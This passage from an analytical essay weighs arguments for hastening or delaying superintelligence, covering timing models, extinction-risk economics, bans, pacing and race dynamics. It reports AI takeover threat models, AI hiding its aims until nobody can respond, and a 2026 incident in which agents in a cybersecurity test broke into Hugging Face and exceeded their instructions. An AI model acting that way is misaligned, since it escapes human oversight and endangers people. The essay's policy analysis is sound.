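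Some of the physics behind this is real. Living things stay ordered by taking in usable energy, from food or sunlight, and giving off heat. The physicist Jeremy England has suggested that, under some conditions, matter with a steady supply of energy tends to form structures that are good at absorbing and dissipating it, and that this might help explain the origin of life. Effective accelerationists extend the idea to evolution, markets and AI, which they see as ways of capturing more energy and using it more intelligently. They want civilisation to continue this by spreading through space.

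England's hypothesis is still speculative, and even if correct, it would not show that people should want to use more energy. A forest fire, for example, dissipates energy faster than the forest did. A planet covered in paperclip factories could use as much energy as a planet full of happy people, and thermodynamics would not favour either. Cancer and ageing are also natural, but accelerationists do not want more of them. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley made this point in 1893, arguing that society makes ethical progress by combating the cosmic process, not by imitating it.

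There is also a problem with urging people to help the universe do what it will do anyway. If the outcome is certain, nobody needs to hurry it, and if it depends on what people do, they need some other reason to choose it. Supporters could reply that a society that resists growth will lose out to one that does not, so it is wiser to work with the tendency. That may be true, but it is a prediction about which society will win, and does not show that this society ought to win.

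The appeal to economic growth is much stronger. Over the past two centuries, growth and technology have made most people far richer and healthier, and many warnings about new machines turned out to be wrong. Andreessen relied heavily on this record in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, where he insisted that technology serves people. But growth has helped ordinary people partly because businesses needed them as workers and customers. If AI could do all the work, output could keep rising even if most people received little of it or were no longer alive.

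Effective accelerationists disagree about how much this would matter. The early statement of principles gives no particular preference to biological life, but other supporters say human flourishing is one of their core values. The physical argument cannot settle the disagreement because it applies equally with or without people.

### Whether a successor's life would be worth living

Any argument from the value of greater minds assumes that those minds would have lives that matter. A machine may be able to design better machines without feeling anything. Bostrom wrote that the inner life of an artificial mind, "if it has one", might be quite different from a human one. If none of humanity's successors were conscious, they could fill the galaxy with advanced engineering that nobody would enjoy.

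Defenders can reply that consciousness probably depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of, so a sufficiently complex machine could be conscious. Many philosophers accept this. But even if a machine could be conscious, the first superintelligence might not be, and there is no agreed test for consciousness. Engineers will select systems for their abilities, and nobody knows whether that also selects for consciousness.

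Even a conscious successor could have a life with little of value in it. Yudkowsky, who had defended the Shiva-Singularity in 2000, argued in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that a future not shaped by human values would contain almost nothing worthwhile. For instance, a mind like ours in every way except that it never got bored might find the best experience available and repeat it forever. This may be too pessimistic, since whales and elephants seem to have worthwhile lives without sharing all human values. But they evolved to have companions, offspring and curiosity, and a designed mind might have none of these.

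Some supporters of succession now accept that only certain successors would be good enough. Daniel Faggella, a writer who hosted a symposium on the subject in San Francisco in June 2025, uses the term "worthy successor" for a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future. He thinks it would have to be conscious and able to keep creating new kinds of value, and he opposes a race to build AGI before people know how to recognise such a being.

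Faggella is right to separate wanting a successor from wanting one quickly. If a successor civilisation could last a billion years, a century's delay would shorten its existence by one ten-millionth. Even a very small improvement in the chance that its members were conscious and had good lives would justify the wait. Chu believes that producing these beings is humanity's mission, but he doubts that the singularity is near, and his argument doesn't require anyone to hurry.

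## Delaying to avoid extinction and irreversible mistakes

The usual case for delaying a singularity is that, if it went wrong, it could kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing. On the impersonal view, which counts those generations, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction can justify a long wait. There would be reasons to delay even without that risk, because a hurried singularity could do other lasting damage, such as giving a few people permanent control over everyone else.

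### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from what looks like an argument for haste. An advanced civilisation could use the energy of the stars to support enormous numbers of people with good lives. That energy now goes to waste, so each year before humanity settles space means losing the lives it could have supported that year. Bostrom estimated this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own.

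1. The supercluster has about 10^13 stars.
2. With very advanced technology, the resources of one star could power about 10^42 computer operations per second.
3. A human brain performs at most about 10^17, so one star could run 10^25 simulated people.
4. The whole supercluster could run 10^38 people at a time. If each lives for about a century, a century's delay costs 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 every second.

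For readers who doubt that a simulated person is a person, Bostrom assumed 10 billion biological humans around each star, which still gives a loss of more than 10 trillion lives for each second of delay. On either estimate, settling space one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity could.

Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can hardly change the date of settlement by more than decades. If the future would last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of it, and cutting the chance of losing all of it by one percentage point would gain about as much. He therefore wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, and that utilitarians should simply minimise that risk.

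This comparison depends on how long the future would last, not on the number of lives per second, because the lives lost to delay and to extinction are of the same kind. To reach his figure, Bostrom assumes that humanity will face little further danger once it has spread through space. If a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction continued forever, humanity could expect to last only another 1,000 years, and reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth about ten years of delay.

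Humanity also could not wait 10 million years at that level of risk, because its chance of surviving even the first 10,000 would be less than one in 20,000. The danger during the wait therefore makes further delay unwise long before the wasted starlight does.

### The best date for humanity's survival

The formula that weighs background risk against transition risk comes from what Bostrom calls a minimalist timing model, which Binder published in 2021. If *h* is the yearly background risk, *p*₀ the transition risk of a launch today and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, humanity's chance of surviving until year *t* and then surviving the launch is

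*V*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)).

To find the date that maximises this chance, differentiate and set the result to zero:

(*h* + *r*) × *p*₀e^(−(*h*+*r*)*t*) = *h* × e^(−*ht*).

Dividing both sides by (*h* + *r*) × e^(−*ht*) leaves the transition risk at the best launch date, and solving for *t* gives the wait:

*p*₀e^(−*rt*) = *h*/(*h* + *r*), so *t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*h* + *r*)/*h*].

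If the background risk is 0.1% a year, and the transition risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year (an *r* of 0.105), the launch should happen when the transition risk has dropped to 0.001/0.106, or about 0.9%, which takes about 38 years. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

The person-affecting model gave a wait of 9.4 years with the same starting risk and rate of safety progress. Nearly all of the difference comes from counting individual deaths instead of extinction. With the average person's 2.5% yearly risk of death in place of 0.1%, Binder's formula gives a wait of 9.1 years. The remaining few months come from the small death rate that Bostrom assumes will continue after a successful launch.

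The following table applies both models to four launch dates.

| Launch in year | Transition risk | Chance that humanity survives | Life expectancy of people alive now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 700 years |
| 9.4 | 18.6% | 81% | 910 years |
| 19.6 | 6.3% | 92% | 819 years |
| 38 | 0.9% | 95% | about 560 years |

By the person-affecting standard, waiting 38 years is worse than launching at once with a 50% chance of killing everyone. But the two standards conflict much less over moderate delays. Waiting about 20 years instead of 9.4 provides roughly three-quarters of the additional chance of survival and reduces the life expectancy of people alive now by a tenth.

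A long wait can make sense even without a pessimistic view of AI. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of a 5 to 10% chance of catastrophe, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). With a starting risk of 5%, Binder's formula recommends waiting about 16 years.

The case for waiting depends on safety research making progress. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by less than about 0.1% a year, waiting only adds background risk, and humanity should launch at once or not at all. A higher background risk also shortens the wait. At 1% a year, the wait would be 17 years, and the risk at launch would be nearly 9%. A government that expects a rival to destroy it might put the background risk to its own survival at about 1% a year. A safety technique that cut the transition risk from 10% to 8% could then lead this government to launch, although humanity as a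 whole would do better to wait.

### Extinction and economic growth

Economists have asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for becoming richer. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) treats this as a choice about when to continue rapid AI progress and when to stop. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each and value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times as much. Using AI for another year is worth the risk until that ratio reaches ten, the growth rate divided by the risk.

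People reach a ratio of ten sooner if the value of extra money falls quickly as they get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, they should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. On the common assumption that the value of extra money falls faster (a risk aversion of 2), they should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start in either case.

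Jones also considers a single launch that brings a one-time risk. With a risk aversion of 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, and only 7.1% for a singularity that immediately gives everyone infinite consumption, because their satisfaction has an upper limit no matter how much they consume. If the AI also halves the death rate, however, the acceptable risk for 10% growth rises to 29%. The prospect of better medicine therefore justifies much more risk than the prospect of wealth.

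In this model, giving more weight to future people lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth. But if AI permanently halves the death rate, every later generation benefits too, and with very little discounting the acceptable risk exceeds 90%.

That last figure compares a launch now with no launch ever, so it is a weaker objection to delay than it looks. A launch 38 years from now would lengthen lives just as much for nearly all the same generations, and it could be much safer. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until people can no longer lower the risk, and to apply his cutoffs only then. He also treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. Many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and they would accept less risk than his figures suggest.

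### The case for a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Their argument has four main steps.

1. Developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody can read from those numbers what the system will try to achieve.
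2. A system that behaves well in training may therefore pursue something else later. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people invented contraception.
3. A superintelligence with other aims would want the matter and energy that people need to live, and people would be unable to stop it.
4. Engineers will get only one attempt. They can test their methods on systems too weak to take over, but if those methods fail on the first system that is strong enough, nobody will be left to correct them.

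In *The Problem*, MIRI's researchers write that they expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, and that they would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

In Bostrom's summary, the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would cover advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. Banning that research matters because better algorithms would let a developer build the same system with fewer chips, making a limit on chips useless. In their book, they suggest that nobody should have more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

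The two authors also propose that genetically engineered geniuses help the world through the transition. This alone would take decades, since such a child born in 2030 would probably not be doing research before the 2050s.

The first step of their argument is well supported, because researchers still understand little of what happens inside large models. The second step shows that training can produce the wrong aims, but not that wrong aims are always deadly. Evolution also made people love their children, and most people who use contraception still love their children.

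The fourth step matters most for the question of timing. Critics reply that developers will not jump from harmless systems to all-powerful ones, and can learn from systems strong enough to do limited harm. Recent evidence supports both sides. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their training had not prevented serious misbehaviour, but people discovered it in time to respond. A more capable system might hide its aims until nobody could respond.

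In Binder's model, the choice between a short pause and a ban depends much more on how quickly safety research is expected to reduce the risk than on how dangerous AI is thought to be at the start. If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, raising the starting risk from 50% to 99% lengthens the best wait only from 38 years to 44. At 1% a year, the best wait with a starting risk of 99% is more than two centuries.

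### When a shorter delay would be enough

A short delay is enough only if safety research is very fast. This table shows how much transition risk would have to fall each year to reach 1% in the time available.

| Starting risk | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 10 years | In 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 68% | 21% | 6% |
| 50% | 98% | 86% | 32% | 9% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 11% |

For a delay to help, findings from today's systems must also apply to much stronger ones, and developers must be able to tell whether the research has succeeded, so that they can extend the delay if it hasn't.

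Gan models an 18-month period in which AI progresses from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. The chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a one-year pause at the start, with the usual amount of safety research, reduces the chance to 40%.

The company could do better by devoting all its computers to safety research for a year and then following its original development path. By then it would have four times as much computing power, so development that had needed half of its computers would need only an eighth, and the rest could keep working on safety. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 8%, even if safety research were about 30% less productive than Gan's main estimate. But customers would lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years, including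 everything they would have received in the first two years.

This does not show that a year is enough. Gan represented strict regulation as a year's pause, and calculated the productivity of safety research from the AI Futures Project's judgment that such regulation could reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. Anyone who doubts that judgment will also doubt the 8%. Gan says nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. He also assumes that knowledge gained from the first systems protects people from all the later ones, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny in their fourth step.

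A government might want to promise both that the danger will stay below a fixed monthly limit and that development will be no more than a year late. Gan's most useful result is that, with his numbers, no rule can guarantee both if safety research might be less than 57% as productive as he estimates.

Gan also separates the danger of running a model, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of each step to a stronger model. Developing AI more slowly increases the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, so extra time makes people safer only if somebody uses it to improve safety.

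A common objection to delay is that safety researchers may need the advanced systems they are trying to make safe. Research done before those systems exist could be irrelevant. Bostrom assumes this when he recommends building quickly and pausing later. Gan agrees that later research may be more productive, but he points out that a late pause does not reduce the dangers that come before it.

The objection is a good reason to save some of the delay for later, but it is a reason to avoid delay altogether only if researchers have already learned most of what they can from present systems. Amodei, of Anthropic, thinks they have hardly started. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that the most informative systems may also be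 the first that can kill everybody.

### Institutions and power

Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners would force governments to rewrite their laws on employment, taxation, policing and war very quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a whole day to say hello. A legislature can easily spend four years on a single bill. In the same amount of time, Amodei writes, AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

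More time would help only if governments used it. They often regulate a technology after it starts causing trouble, as they did with cars, so a complete halt might only delay their response. The argument for more time therefore supports slow progress better than a ban, because slow progress gives institutions something to react to.

The speed of AI progress also affects how power is distributed. In Gan's scenario, AI covers the upper half of its range of ability in the last three months. A company with a three-month lead could therefore reach the top of that range while its nearest rival was only halfway. If the same progress took many years, a three-month lead would matter much less, and rivals, courts and voters would have more chance to restrain the leader.

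Amodei discussed this danger in a January 2026 essay, although he runs one of the companies. Quartz quotes his doubt that humanity's social and political systems "possess the maturity" for the power they are about to receive. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he thinks AI could be abused within democracies and supports laws to protect civil liberties there.

Delay can also concentrate power, because somebody has to enforce it. An authority that could inspect every large data centre in the world would be very powerful. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) suggest that it might be better to give one actor a decisive advantage if this could prevent a catastrophic failure of coordination. If only democracies slow down, authoritarian governments could catch up, which is why Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Fear of concentrated power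 therefore supports a delay that many countries share and supervise much more strongly than one that a single country imposes on itself or on everyone else.

### Keeping the choice open

People who delay superintelligence can still launch it later, but they can't undo a launch that goes wrong. Economists say waiting has option value when a decision is irreversible and better information may arrive. Jones cites Acemoglu and Lensman's finding that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harms are partly irreversible.

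Suppose a new system has either a 2% or a 60% chance of killing everyone, and each possibility is equally likely. Suppose also that a successful launch is worth 100, extinction 0, and a future without superintelligence 50. Launching immediately is then worth 69 on average, and never launching is worth 50. If a few years of testing would reveal the system's risk without reducing it, people could launch the safer kind and abandon the other, which is worth 74 on average. A 1% risk of extinction during the wait reduces that to about 73, so the information gained from testing still makes waiting better than launching immediately.

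The gain from waiting to learn more disappears if people would launch regardless of what they learned, or if they could learn only by launching. Delay can also destroy options. A country that waits may permanently lose its lead, and people who die during the delay can't be brought back. A temporary ban might also become permanent because the agencies that enforce it don't want to give it up or because voters get used to it.

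A ban that never ended could be an existential catastrophe, since Bostrom's definition in *Astronomical Waste* includes anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential. If a ban had a 0.5% chance each year of becoming permanent, and this were as bad as extinction, the best wait in the worked example would fall from 38 years to 21. Most people would much prefer a healthy world without superintelligence to extinction, so the wait should probably be shortened by less than this. Supporters of a ban still have a strong reason to say in advance how it would end.

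### What the main calls ask for

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Besides extinction, the statement mentions people becoming economically obsolete, losses of freedom and control, and threats to national security. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign it.

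The second condition turns the argument from consent into a policy. It resembles Häggström's demand for majority consent, though the Statement gives no method for measuring public support. A referendum in every country is hard to imagine, and in dictatorships it would mean little. Consent also has to be informed, but experts' estimates of the danger range from a few per cent to near certainty, so voters could hardly know what they were agreeing to. Delay would leave time to gather better evidence and inform the public, though it would not guarantee a fair decision. People who haven't been born can't consent, and under the Statement only present voters could protect their interests.

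The first condition may be impossible to meet. Scientists might never reach a consensus about a system that nobody is allowed to build, and a few determined sceptics could keep the ban in place for decades. A fixed date would avoid this problem, but it might arrive while the risk was still high. In Binder's model, the delay should end when another year of safety work would improve the chance of success by no more than the background risk. That rule is sensible, but people would have to estimate both quantities to follow it.

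The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 is less restrictive. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, most of its signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents do. The opponents imagine progress that is very fast by historical standards, while the signatories want to prevent something far faster. Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety and compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not fitting a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour. One can therefore support the letter and still want superintelligence fairly soon, as long as it does not come from an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz accepts that pacing would give some group of people a collective means of steering the world, and that there are reasons to worry about this.

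Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. According to the Indian Express, his two reasons were that AI systems had begun to help build their successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how agents could exceed their instructions. He warned that within six to twelve months, more powerful agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

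Amodei's plan has three parts. Independent evaluators would work inside each leading company, with access much like an employee's, and check whether the company followed its own safety rules. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law might get in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says he does not want to stop training or technical progress.

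He thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. To halve in two years, the risk would have to fall by about 29% a year, which is much faster than the 10% in the worked example but much slower than the 86% needed to cut it from 50% to 1% in the same time. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the risk depends heavily on how people build and govern it. This is a fair criticism of simple timing models, in which the risk falls automatically over time.

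Some pacing proposals would still allow a lot of danger. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month. If three companies operated at this limit for a year, the chance of catastrophe would be about 30%. By contrast, the launch in the impersonal worked example carries a risk of 0.9%.

### Those who cannot wait

A 38-year delay would be very bad for people alive now. At the present death rate, about 2.4 billion people would die in that time. The old and the sick would be the first to lose their chance to benefit from a singularity. Poor people might also be more willing to take the gamble of going ahead, according to Jones, because extra income would improve their lives more than a rich person's. Treaties and safety standards, however, come mostly from healthy, well-off people.

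Supporters of delay can reply that a failed launch would kill the poor and the sick too, and that a successful one might not help them if its owners kept the benefits. The second point depends on evidence that the owners would do this, and it could also be a reason to demand wider access instead of delay. A better reply is that less capable systems could still help researchers find drugs during a delay, and rich countries could spend more on existing treatments. But these measures would probably save far fewer lives than a cure for ageing, and supporters of a strict ban would have to allow those systems to run.

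A short delay means far fewer deaths during the wait. If waiting two more years reduces the risk from 20% to 15%, the delay saves more people now alive than it loses, even if future generations count for nothing. Amodei, whose father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, can therefore ask for an extra year or two on behalf of existing people. Someone who wants to wait until the risk is below 1% will usually have to appeal to the interests of future generations.

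## Whether anyone can change the date

The arguments for hastening superintelligence and for delaying it both assume that someone can change when it arrives. Many people deny this, at least for delay. Some think nothing can hold the technology back. Others think people could hold it back for a while, but that this would only leave its development to someone more dangerous.

### Inevitable, but not on a fixed date

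In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will. He thought research would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, because each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage. He argued that a law against such machines would only ensure that someone else built them first. But he thought people were still free to influence how the singularity starts, and compared it to an avalanche, which something small can set off.

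Similar claims have appeared ever since. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that self-replicating technologies such as nanobots were inevitable, and that people should oversee them instead of giving them up. In 2025, Sutton argued that no single authority could stop AI research. That same year, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, compared humanity to a stream running downhill. They pointed out that inventors have often made the same discovery independently at about the same time. In their view, people can choose only whether to hasten full automation themselves or wait for others to bring it about.

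These arguments bear on whether the technology will come, but hardly on when. Everyone dies eventually, but a smoker who quits may still gain ten years. If two inventors make the same discovery five years apart, stopping the first delays it by five years. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, suspects that people who worry about AI often miss this. She thinks they tend to treat any nonzero force as unlimited, so if nobody can stall AI forever, they assume that nobody can stall it at all.

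Superintelligence arrives when the first project to build it succeeds. Suppose the leading company would finish in January 2030 and its nearest rival in April. If the leader works faster, it brings the date forward by the time it saves. If it gives up, superintelligence arrives only three months later. One project is therefore enough to hasten superintelligence, but a long delay requires nearly all of them to slow down.

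If the leader gave up, the delay could be longer than three months if the rival had been copying the leader's methods, or shorter if the leader's staff and investors moved to the rival. Controlling the supply of something all the projects need, such as advanced chips, gives more control over the date than any one company has.

### Technologies that people slowed down

Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed because of safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. In the 1970s, biologists organised a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments and then agreed on rules for resuming them. Few countries have pursued human cloning or genetic enhancement, even though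 these might make them more competitive and no treaty binds them all. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies in China.

She also thinks economic incentives are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

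Cases such as human cloning, nuclear power and penicillin are good evidence that technology has no fixed timetable, but AI differs from most of them. Cloning people would take decades to benefit a country, and electricity companies that gave up nuclear power could burn coal. Companies already earn large sums from AI, and it has obvious military uses. AI also attracts heavy investment, whereas penicillin was neglected. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, much of it on data centres.

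Nuclear weapons are a closer match, because they give a country a decisive military advantage, yet governments have limited their spread to nine states. But those limits came after the first bomb was built. If the first superintelligence could kill everyone, limits imposed after it was built would come too late.

Grace also argues, to people who are very pessimistic about AI, that there is no economic pressure to build a superintelligence that would kill its makers, except by mistake. It would be at least as useless to them as a machine that spreads caviar on roads, which nobody builds because nobody would gain from it. This is right, but mistakes are the main worry. Developers who think the danger is 2% will expect to profit from a system that others are certain would kill them, so the date depends partly on whether those developers can be persuaded that the danger is greater.

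### The principle of Nonsuppression

Yudkowsky gave four reasons in 2000 for not suppressing other people's technologies.

- The practical reason is that a ban in democracies would leave the work to rogue states or terrorists. He argued that refusing to develop nuclear weapons in the Second World War could have handed victory to Hitler, or later to Stalin.
- He also saw a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side gains by acting against the other but both would do better if neither did. For every futurist who loved AI and feared nanotechnology, there was probably another with the opposite view. If they sabotaged each other, less far-sighted organisations would end up in charge of both.
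- He thought fear of technology would spread from nanotechnology to AI, and compared campaigning for a ban to dropping a match in a fireworks factory.
- His ethical reason was that people are too fallible to be sure that they know better than the developers they want to stop.

Only the practical reason implies that suppression would fail, and the wartime example is weaker than it looks. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Grace also notes that the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues kept some nuclear research out of the journals to avoid helping Germany. They were trying to slow a dangerous rival by suppressing information, which they could do without stopping their own work.

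The other three reasons would apply even if suppression worked. The prisoner's dilemma arises between camps that fear each other's technology, so it barely applies when people fear the technology they are building themselves. The warning about spreading fear holds only if regulating AI would be bad, which is the point in dispute. And if people are too fallible to stop a technology, they may also be too fallible to impose it on everyone else.

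In his principle of Solidarity, Yudkowsky added that delay was pointless because it would leave humanity with the same basic options while many people died of old age. He had four living grandparents and wanted them to stay alive. But attempts to delay the singularity can cause such deaths only if they change its date. Humanity's options would also change if people used the extra time to learn how to build a safer machine.

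### "If we stop, someone worse will build it"

The most common argument against slowing down today is about rivals. It has five premises.

1. If we stop, someone else will build superintelligence.
2. They will do so soon, so our stopping will gain the world little time.
3. They will be more careless than we are, or will use it for worse ends.
4. If we build it first, we can control it and limit the harm that they do.
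5. Going ahead ourselves does not make the race much faster or more dangerous.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom gives some support to the first premise. If many developers are close to the front, at least one of them will probably go ahead without proper safeguards. If ten developers each have an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do is only about 35%. But the number of competitors depends partly on the leaders, because publishing code and methods helps others catch up. A company that publishes its methods and then says it can't slow down because of its rivals is partly responsible for that competition.

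The second premise looks plausible at present. Bostrom writes in his 2026 paper that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months.

The third is harder to assess, because people on each side tend to believe it about the other. A Chinese official could make the same argument about American companies. Racing can also cause the carelessness people fear. Bostrom and colleagues warn that developers in a race may invest less in safety, refuse to wait for tests and avoid controls that slow their systems. In an extreme case, a safe system might run a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one.

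Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, disputes the fourth premise, arguing that an AI race, unlike an ordinary arms race, may be won by the AI itself instead of a country. If a superintelligence built in a hurry would escape anyone's control, there is little point in building it first. The fifth premise is doubtful for any leading company, because the company's successes attract money to the whole industry and show rivals which methods work.

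Even someone who accepts all five premises does not have to race. Bostrom gives the example of a control method that takes six months to build and test once the rest of the system is ready. Suppose that launching without this work carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and that the risk falls steadily to 15% over the six months. Suppose also that the rival would launch as soon as it could, with a 40% risk. A treaty would forbid either side to launch until its own risk had fallen to 15%.

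| Our lead | Can each side check that the other has stopped? | Safest course | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Not needed | Pause alone for 6 months | 15% |
| 3 months | No | Pause alone for 3 months | 21% |
| 3 months | Yes | Treaty | 15% |
| None | No | Launch at once | 30% |
| None | Yes | Treaty | 15% |

Racing is the best choice only when there is no lead and no way to verify compliance with a treaty. A treaty can be worth signing even when verification is imperfect. With a three-month lead, it beats acting alone as long as the chance that the rival cheats and launches first is below about 25%. With no lead, that limit rises to 60%, because the alternative is worse. On these numbers, a close race is a reason to accept more risk of cheating, although people often cite it as a reason not to trust a treaty. The limits would be lower for a government that feared conquest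 by its rival as much as extinction.

Inspectors could probably find the largest AI data centres, because buildings that use so much electricity are hard to hide. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking puts the biggest at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. A few researchers working on better algorithms would be much easier to hide, so a treaty based on inspections would become less reliable as better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed for superintelligence.

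### Computing power that builds up during a pause

A pause might also make later progress more abrupt. Suppose the computing power available to the largest developers triples every year, and governments forbid larger training runs for four years. The first run after the pause could be 81 times as large as the last one before it. If better algorithms also doubled the value of each chip every year, the effective jump would be about 1,300-fold. Researchers call this stored-up capacity a hardware or compute overhang. Without the pause, people would have seen several intermediate generations of AI and had time to learn from each.

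Bostrom thinks the burst of progress after a pause could be riskier than steady development. In an extreme case, the pause might last until superintelligence could run on consumer hardware, when nobody could control who built it. He argued in 2017 that if hardware was plentiful and only one final idea was missing, a small group might find that idea and take control of the future. Some people therefore favour faster progress now, while chips are still scarce enough to keep each step small.

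The surplus builds up only if chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause. Chipmakers invest mainly because they expect customers. Data centres accounted for $89 billion of Nvidia's $96 billion quarterly revenue (Fortune, *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, August 2026). A long halt to new models would probably reduce chipmakers' investment, though companies would still buy chips to run the models they had. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed ban would largely avoid a surplus, since it also covers chips and algorithms. Speeding up AI development doesn't clearly shrink the surplus, because the money that funds it also pays for more chip factories.

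Governments could also end a pause in stages. If they let the largest training runs triple each year, developers would take four years to use up an 81-fold surplus, and people would still have experience with the intermediate generations. Governments would have to keep limiting training runs after the pause, when companies would be most impatient. The argument is therefore strong against a pause that limits only the size of training runs and ends overnight, but much weaker against one that also covers hardware and ends gradually.

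### Bostrom's fourteen warnings

The hardware surplus is one of fourteen ways Bostrom thinks a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. The fourteen work through four main mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Work moves elsewhere | Development continues underground or in less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security shifts it to the military. Countries cheat on an agreement, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. |
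| Politics turns against caution | An early pause seems pointless, so people refuse a later one. Warnings go unheeded, no disaster follows, and the people who gave them lose credibility. The campaign draws governments' attention to AI's strategic value. Some campaigners become violent and opinion polarises. AI companies close ranks and sideline safety researchers. |
| Dangers grow during the wait | A recession makes people fight over limited resources. Existing AI and other threats continue without better AI to counter them. Computing power and algorithms pile up. |
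| The rules are bad or never end | Paperwork replaces real safety work. Enforcement creates a powerful apparatus of control. A short pause turns into a permanent ban. |

Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these is, and they could not all happen to their full extent. A pause that rivals could evade well enough to overtake the countries obeying it is unlikely to stop AI forever, because a permanent pause would have to be strict enough to leave little room for cheating. Most of the political failures could also follow from a campaign that never achieved a pause, though Bostrom mentions possible benefits of a failed campaign, such as more money for safety research.

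Bostrom describes two ways a pause could become permanent. The first is procrastination. People give far more weight to immediate discomfort than to discomfort a little later, so a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water may keep putting it off for another minute. Decision-makers might postpone a launch in the same way each time the date arrived. The second could happen even if every decision-maker's preferences were consistent over time. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group will have its own good reasons to wait a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay unless a single body controlled the timing.

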